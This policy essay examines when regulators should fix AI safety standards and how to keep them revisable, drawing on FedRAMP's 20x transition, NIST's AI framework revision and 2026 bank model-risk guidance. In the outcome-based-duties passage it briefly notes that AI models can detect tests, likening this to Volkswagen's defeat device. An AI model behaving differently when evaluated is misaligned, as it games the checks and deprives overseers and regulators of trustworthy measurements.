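A regulator that doesn't want to displace better methods can wait until researchers know which tests work, or it can require a test now and make it easy to replace. David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) describes the danger of waiting. While a technology is young, governments can steer it easily but can't predict its effects. By the time they understand the effects, people have built so much around the technology that it is hard to change. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) applies Collingridge's dilemma to generative AI, where many risks became apparent only after companies had released the systems widely.

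A required test is easy to replace while few firms use it, but at that stage nobody has much evidence about whether it works.

### The case for early standards

Faveri, Shank and two colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning from Past Successes and Failures to Guide AI Interoperability* that governments should agree on AI standards before incompatible practices become entrenched. Their best example is the International Telegraph Convention of 1865, in which twenty nations agreed on common rules while their networks were still growing. Co-author Philip Dawson heads policy at Armilla AI, which assesses and insures AI systems and would probably benefit from common standards.

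The telegraph is only a partial guide to AI safety. When two countries' systems didn't match, clerks at the border had to copy out each message and hand it over, so everyone could see the problem and tell when a common rule had solved it. By contrast, two bias audits that use different measures will both produce a report, and readers cannot tell from the reports which audit missed discrimination. The telegraph example therefore supports early agreement on matters such as log formats and field names more than on what counts as safe.

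Faveri and colleagues' other examples support setting standards early only if the standards can change. The EU's INSPIRE Directive of 2007 set rules for sharing environmental data that suited fixed datasets but not live sensors, and the Netherlands had to build costly software to connect its air-quality systems. A later project, NanoDefine, built software to help firms decide whether a material counted as a nanomaterial. The software was designed to accept new methods and definitions, so it still worked after the European Commission revised the official definition. Compliance tooling can evidently make a template easier to revise if the tool's designers plan for revision.

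Two other arguments support acting early. Carvão and colleagues note that rules can give firms the predictability they need for long-term investment. A rough standard can also improve practice at the weakest organizations, as compliance apparently did for American hospitals with immature security.

### The case for waiting

Carvão and colleagues also warn that detailed rules for a new technology can freeze early assumptions into law. A good example is NIST's 2004 password guideline, which gave passwords a poorly supported bonus for mixing character types.

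The White House has a different reason for restraint. Its July 2025 plan, quoted in IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan*, calls AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". This argument is about economic growth, and it would apply even to a rule with an excellent test. The White House doesn't oppose measurement, since the plan also recommends ways to evaluate AI and develop standards.

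Waiting for a final test may be futile. In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. NIST presents the proof as support for continuously monitoring and updating the security of AI systems. If security methods must keep changing, a regulator that starts late will still have to revise its standards.

While a regulator waits, vendors can sell their own interpretations of the rules. Privacy vendors did this before the GDPR became enforceable, and AI vendors can do the same while the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems are on hold.

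Suppose a rough standard would prevent $3 million of harm a year, and a better one will be ready in three years. Waiting would allow $9 million of harm. If the regulator acts now, there is a 50% chance it will later have to move 200 firms to a different test, so acting now is better if each move costs less than $90,000. But if half the firms would build their own methods during the wait and then have to replace them, acting now is better however much a move costs, because the expected number of moves is 100 either way. This calculation leaves out any better testing that the rough standard would displace, and including it could reverse the result.

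Much of the dispute about timing therefore depends on the cost of changing a standard later, which lawmakers can partly control.

### Ways to keep a standard open to change

A law can require the "state of the art", meaning the best methods available at the time, so that the duty becomes stricter as methods improve, without an amendment. The EU's code for general-purpose models uses this standard for safety tests. Courts have sometimes enforced similar duties even when most of an industry fell short of them. In a 1932 American case, two barges had sunk in a storm, and their tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports. Most tug owners didn't supply radios, but the appeals court still held the owner liable, because an entire industry can be slow to adopt a useful device. Judges who reason this way would resist legal endogeneity, which they would encourage if they considered only what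 other firms do, especially in AI, where a handful of developers largely determine the best current practice.

An outcome-based duty sets a result and lets firms choose how to reach it, but someone still has to measure the result. American law limited car emissions and let manufacturers decide how to meet the limits. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected the official test and reduced emissions only during the test. AI models that detect tests create the same problem. Outcomes are also a poor guide to the risk of rare disasters, because a developer can have a clean record until the first one happens.

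Equivalence routes let a firm use another method if it proves that the method works as well. Hospitals have such a route for de-identifying records, and merchants have one for passwords. Each firm has to pay for its own proof, so the standard method keeps its advantage. FedRAMP (2026), the US government's security programme for cloud services, includes a provision on approved alternative frameworks in its rules for one class of certification. If a regulator approves an alternative once for everyone, later users don't have to repeat the proof.

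Expiry dates force a decision about renewal, but that decision can be a formality. For example, the White House routinely renews federal paperwork requirements when they expire, as it did with the record-keeping rules of the 1978 hiring guidelines. Expiry dates work better when officials must also give evidence for renewal.

A rule with a scheduled review stays in force if nobody acts. SB 53 requires California officials to recommend updates to definitions every year, and the compute threshold is the obvious candidate, but the legislature can ignore the recommendations and the process has no track record yet.

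Formal objections let the EU correct a harmonised standard without rewriting the law behind it. In 2015, the Commission withheld the presumption of conformity from the part of an earth-moving machinery standard that dealt with the driver's view, while the rest kept its legal effect. The Commission can also write common specifications as a fallback when standards are missing, but it has chosen not to do so for high-risk AI. This option gives standards bodies little reason to hurry if they don't expect the Commission to use it.

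The most useful approach may be to separate the legal duty from the named metric. New York's law could require employers to look for unjustified differences between applicants, while the city published a list of accepted measures and updated it as research improved. The city could then remove a bad measure and the duty would remain, just as the federal requirement for job-related hiring methods outlasted the references to the 1978 guidelines.

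### FedRAMP's new template

FedRAMP, which decides whether cloud services are secure enough for federal agencies, is replacing an approach it has used since 2011. Under the old process, Rev5, a provider writes long descriptions of its security controls and an assessor examines them at one point in time. According to GRC Report's *Proof Over Paperwork*, the new process, 20x, relies on shorter security indicators, machine-readable evidence and continuous checks of the live system.

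FedRAMP has set a timetable for ending Rev5. 20x began as a pilot in 2025 and became widely available in June 2026. FedRAMP will stop accepting new Rev5 certifications on 11 June 2027, and existing ones will remain active until at least the end of 2028, unless it receives other instructions.

Cost and capacity seem to have been the main motives. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) says earlier reforms had not delivered the speed, clarity and scalability that agencies and providers needed. The pilots and public comments gave evidence on whether the process was practical, but the announcement doesn't compare security breaches under the two methods. Politics affected the pace, as FedRAMP said in an earlier notice that it would accelerate the transition after discussions with the community and in line with White House priorities.

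FedRAMP could make this change because it controls access to federal customers. A provider that wants those customers can't stay with Rev5 just because its competitors do, so no provider has to move first. Fifteen years of habits among providers and assessors did not prevent the replacement, which is strong evidence that a template can be replaced even when it has established tooling.

The new template keeps some of the old one. An indicator on staff training in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) lists related controls from the NIST catalogue, which Rev5 also uses. FedRAMP added eight more controls in October 2026. These links should let providers reuse some of their old records, but they also encourage providers to think about security in the old categories.

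### NIST's AI framework

NIST promised to review its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) regularly, and listed evolving technology, other standards and users' experience as reasons for updates. It later responded to new technology by adding a supplement on generative AI.

The current revision instead stems from the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), in which the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The White House said this would protect free speech and keep "social engineering agendas" out of AI that the government buys. NIST still listed the task in its *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) in March 2026, and in August its website described the revised version as in progress.

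This is a political revision. NIST reversed its password advice after researchers found better ways to protect passwords, but the White House didn't argue that they had made a similar advance in measuring misinformation or bias. A government may legitimately change its priorities, but when it drops a topic from the framework, companies can't infer that the risk has become smaller.

The change may not require much new software. A vendor can keep the framework's four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and delete a few topics. Since the framework is voluntary, a company can also keep testing for misinformation, though this may be harder to fund if staff had cited the framework to justify the work.

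### Bank regulators' guidance on models

On 17 April 2026, three US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk: the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Model risk is the danger of losing money because a statistical model, such as one that predicts whether borrowers will repay, is wrong or misused.

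The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* gives banks more discretion by letting the timing of validation depend on the model and how often it changes. The OCC had already told community banks in 2025 that the older guidance did not require annual validation, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). This clarification suggests that some people had come to treat annual validation as a requirement. The agencies expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The FDIC's previous cut-off was $1 billion, according to Sullivan & Cromwell.

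Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the new guidance, but they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to illegal, unsafe or unsound practices. A bank with a better way to test a model can therefore use that method without first proving it equivalent to the one in the guidance.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) cites fifteen years of supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling as reasons for the change. The OCC (2026) links it to reducing "unnecessary burden". The Bank Policy Institute, a bank trade association, had called for the repeal of the 2011 guidance in April 2025 and won support from some Republican lawmakers, according to Central Banking's *BPI says SR 11-7 should go; bank model risk chiefs say ‘no’*. PYMNTS reports that the institute also considered the guidance unsuitable for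 AI models that can give different answers to the same question.

Cost and lobbying probably explain more than new evidence about testing does. The agencies described their experience only in general terms, and they excluded generative AI and AI agents, the newest models, because the technology was changing quickly. Senior risk managers at some of the institute's own member banks had wanted to keep the old guidance. They had built their work around it, so they had a personal interest in keeping it, but they also knew best which problems it caught.

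American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticized the exclusion for leaving bankers to work out rules for the newest models themselves. In November, the OCC gave its examiners a separate framework for these models and described it as a living document. The OCC (2026) suggests classifying AI by the harm it could cause and how much authority it has, not by how advanced it is. A simple program that can make payments may therefore need stricter controls than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework doesn't set supervisory expectations for banks, although a cautious bank will probably read it as a guide to what examiners will ask.

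### The price of revisability

Sudden change creates uncertainty. After the April guidance, a model risk executive quoted in *Hopes, fears and ‘mass confusion’* said "nobody knows what to do". A bank may not welcome greater freedom if it has to guess how an examiner will judge its choices. FedRAMP has tried to limit this uncertainty by promising to keep its new rules stable until the end of 2028, according to MeriTalk.

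Revisions also make firms pay for compliance repeatedly. Suppose each revision costs an industry $K$. After a revision, the yearly harm from using an outdated standard starts at zero and grows by $h$ each year. If the regulator revises the standard every $T$ years, the average yearly cost is

$$\frac{K}{T} + \frac{hT}{2},$$

which is lowest when

$$T = \sqrt{\frac{2K}{h}}.$$

If a revision costs $10 million and the yearly harm grows by $5 million each year, the best interval between revisions is two years. In a slower field, where the harm grows by only $200,000 a year, it is ten years. If a revision costs $40 million, the best interval doubles in either field. AI standards should therefore change more often than most, but regulators can justify frequent changes only if they keep each one cheap, for example by adding a few controls to an indicator instead of replacing the whole certification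 process.

Each revision is also an opportunity to lobby. Carvão and colleagues cite George Stigler's 1971 argument that firms with much at stake in a rule have more reason to influence it than members of the public, who each have little at stake. The six companies in the White House accord can influence the rules more directly, because they appear to be writing the minimum standards due in January 2027.

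Lobbyists can also target a rule that has no review date. The Bank Policy Institute sought repeal of guidance that had stood for almost fifteen years, and the White House ordered changes to NIST's framework through a policy plan. Regular reviews would give lobbyists more chances to influence a rule, but researchers, small firms and the public would also know when to submit evidence. To help that evidence influence decisions, a regulator could publish its reasons for each change and the test results that support it.
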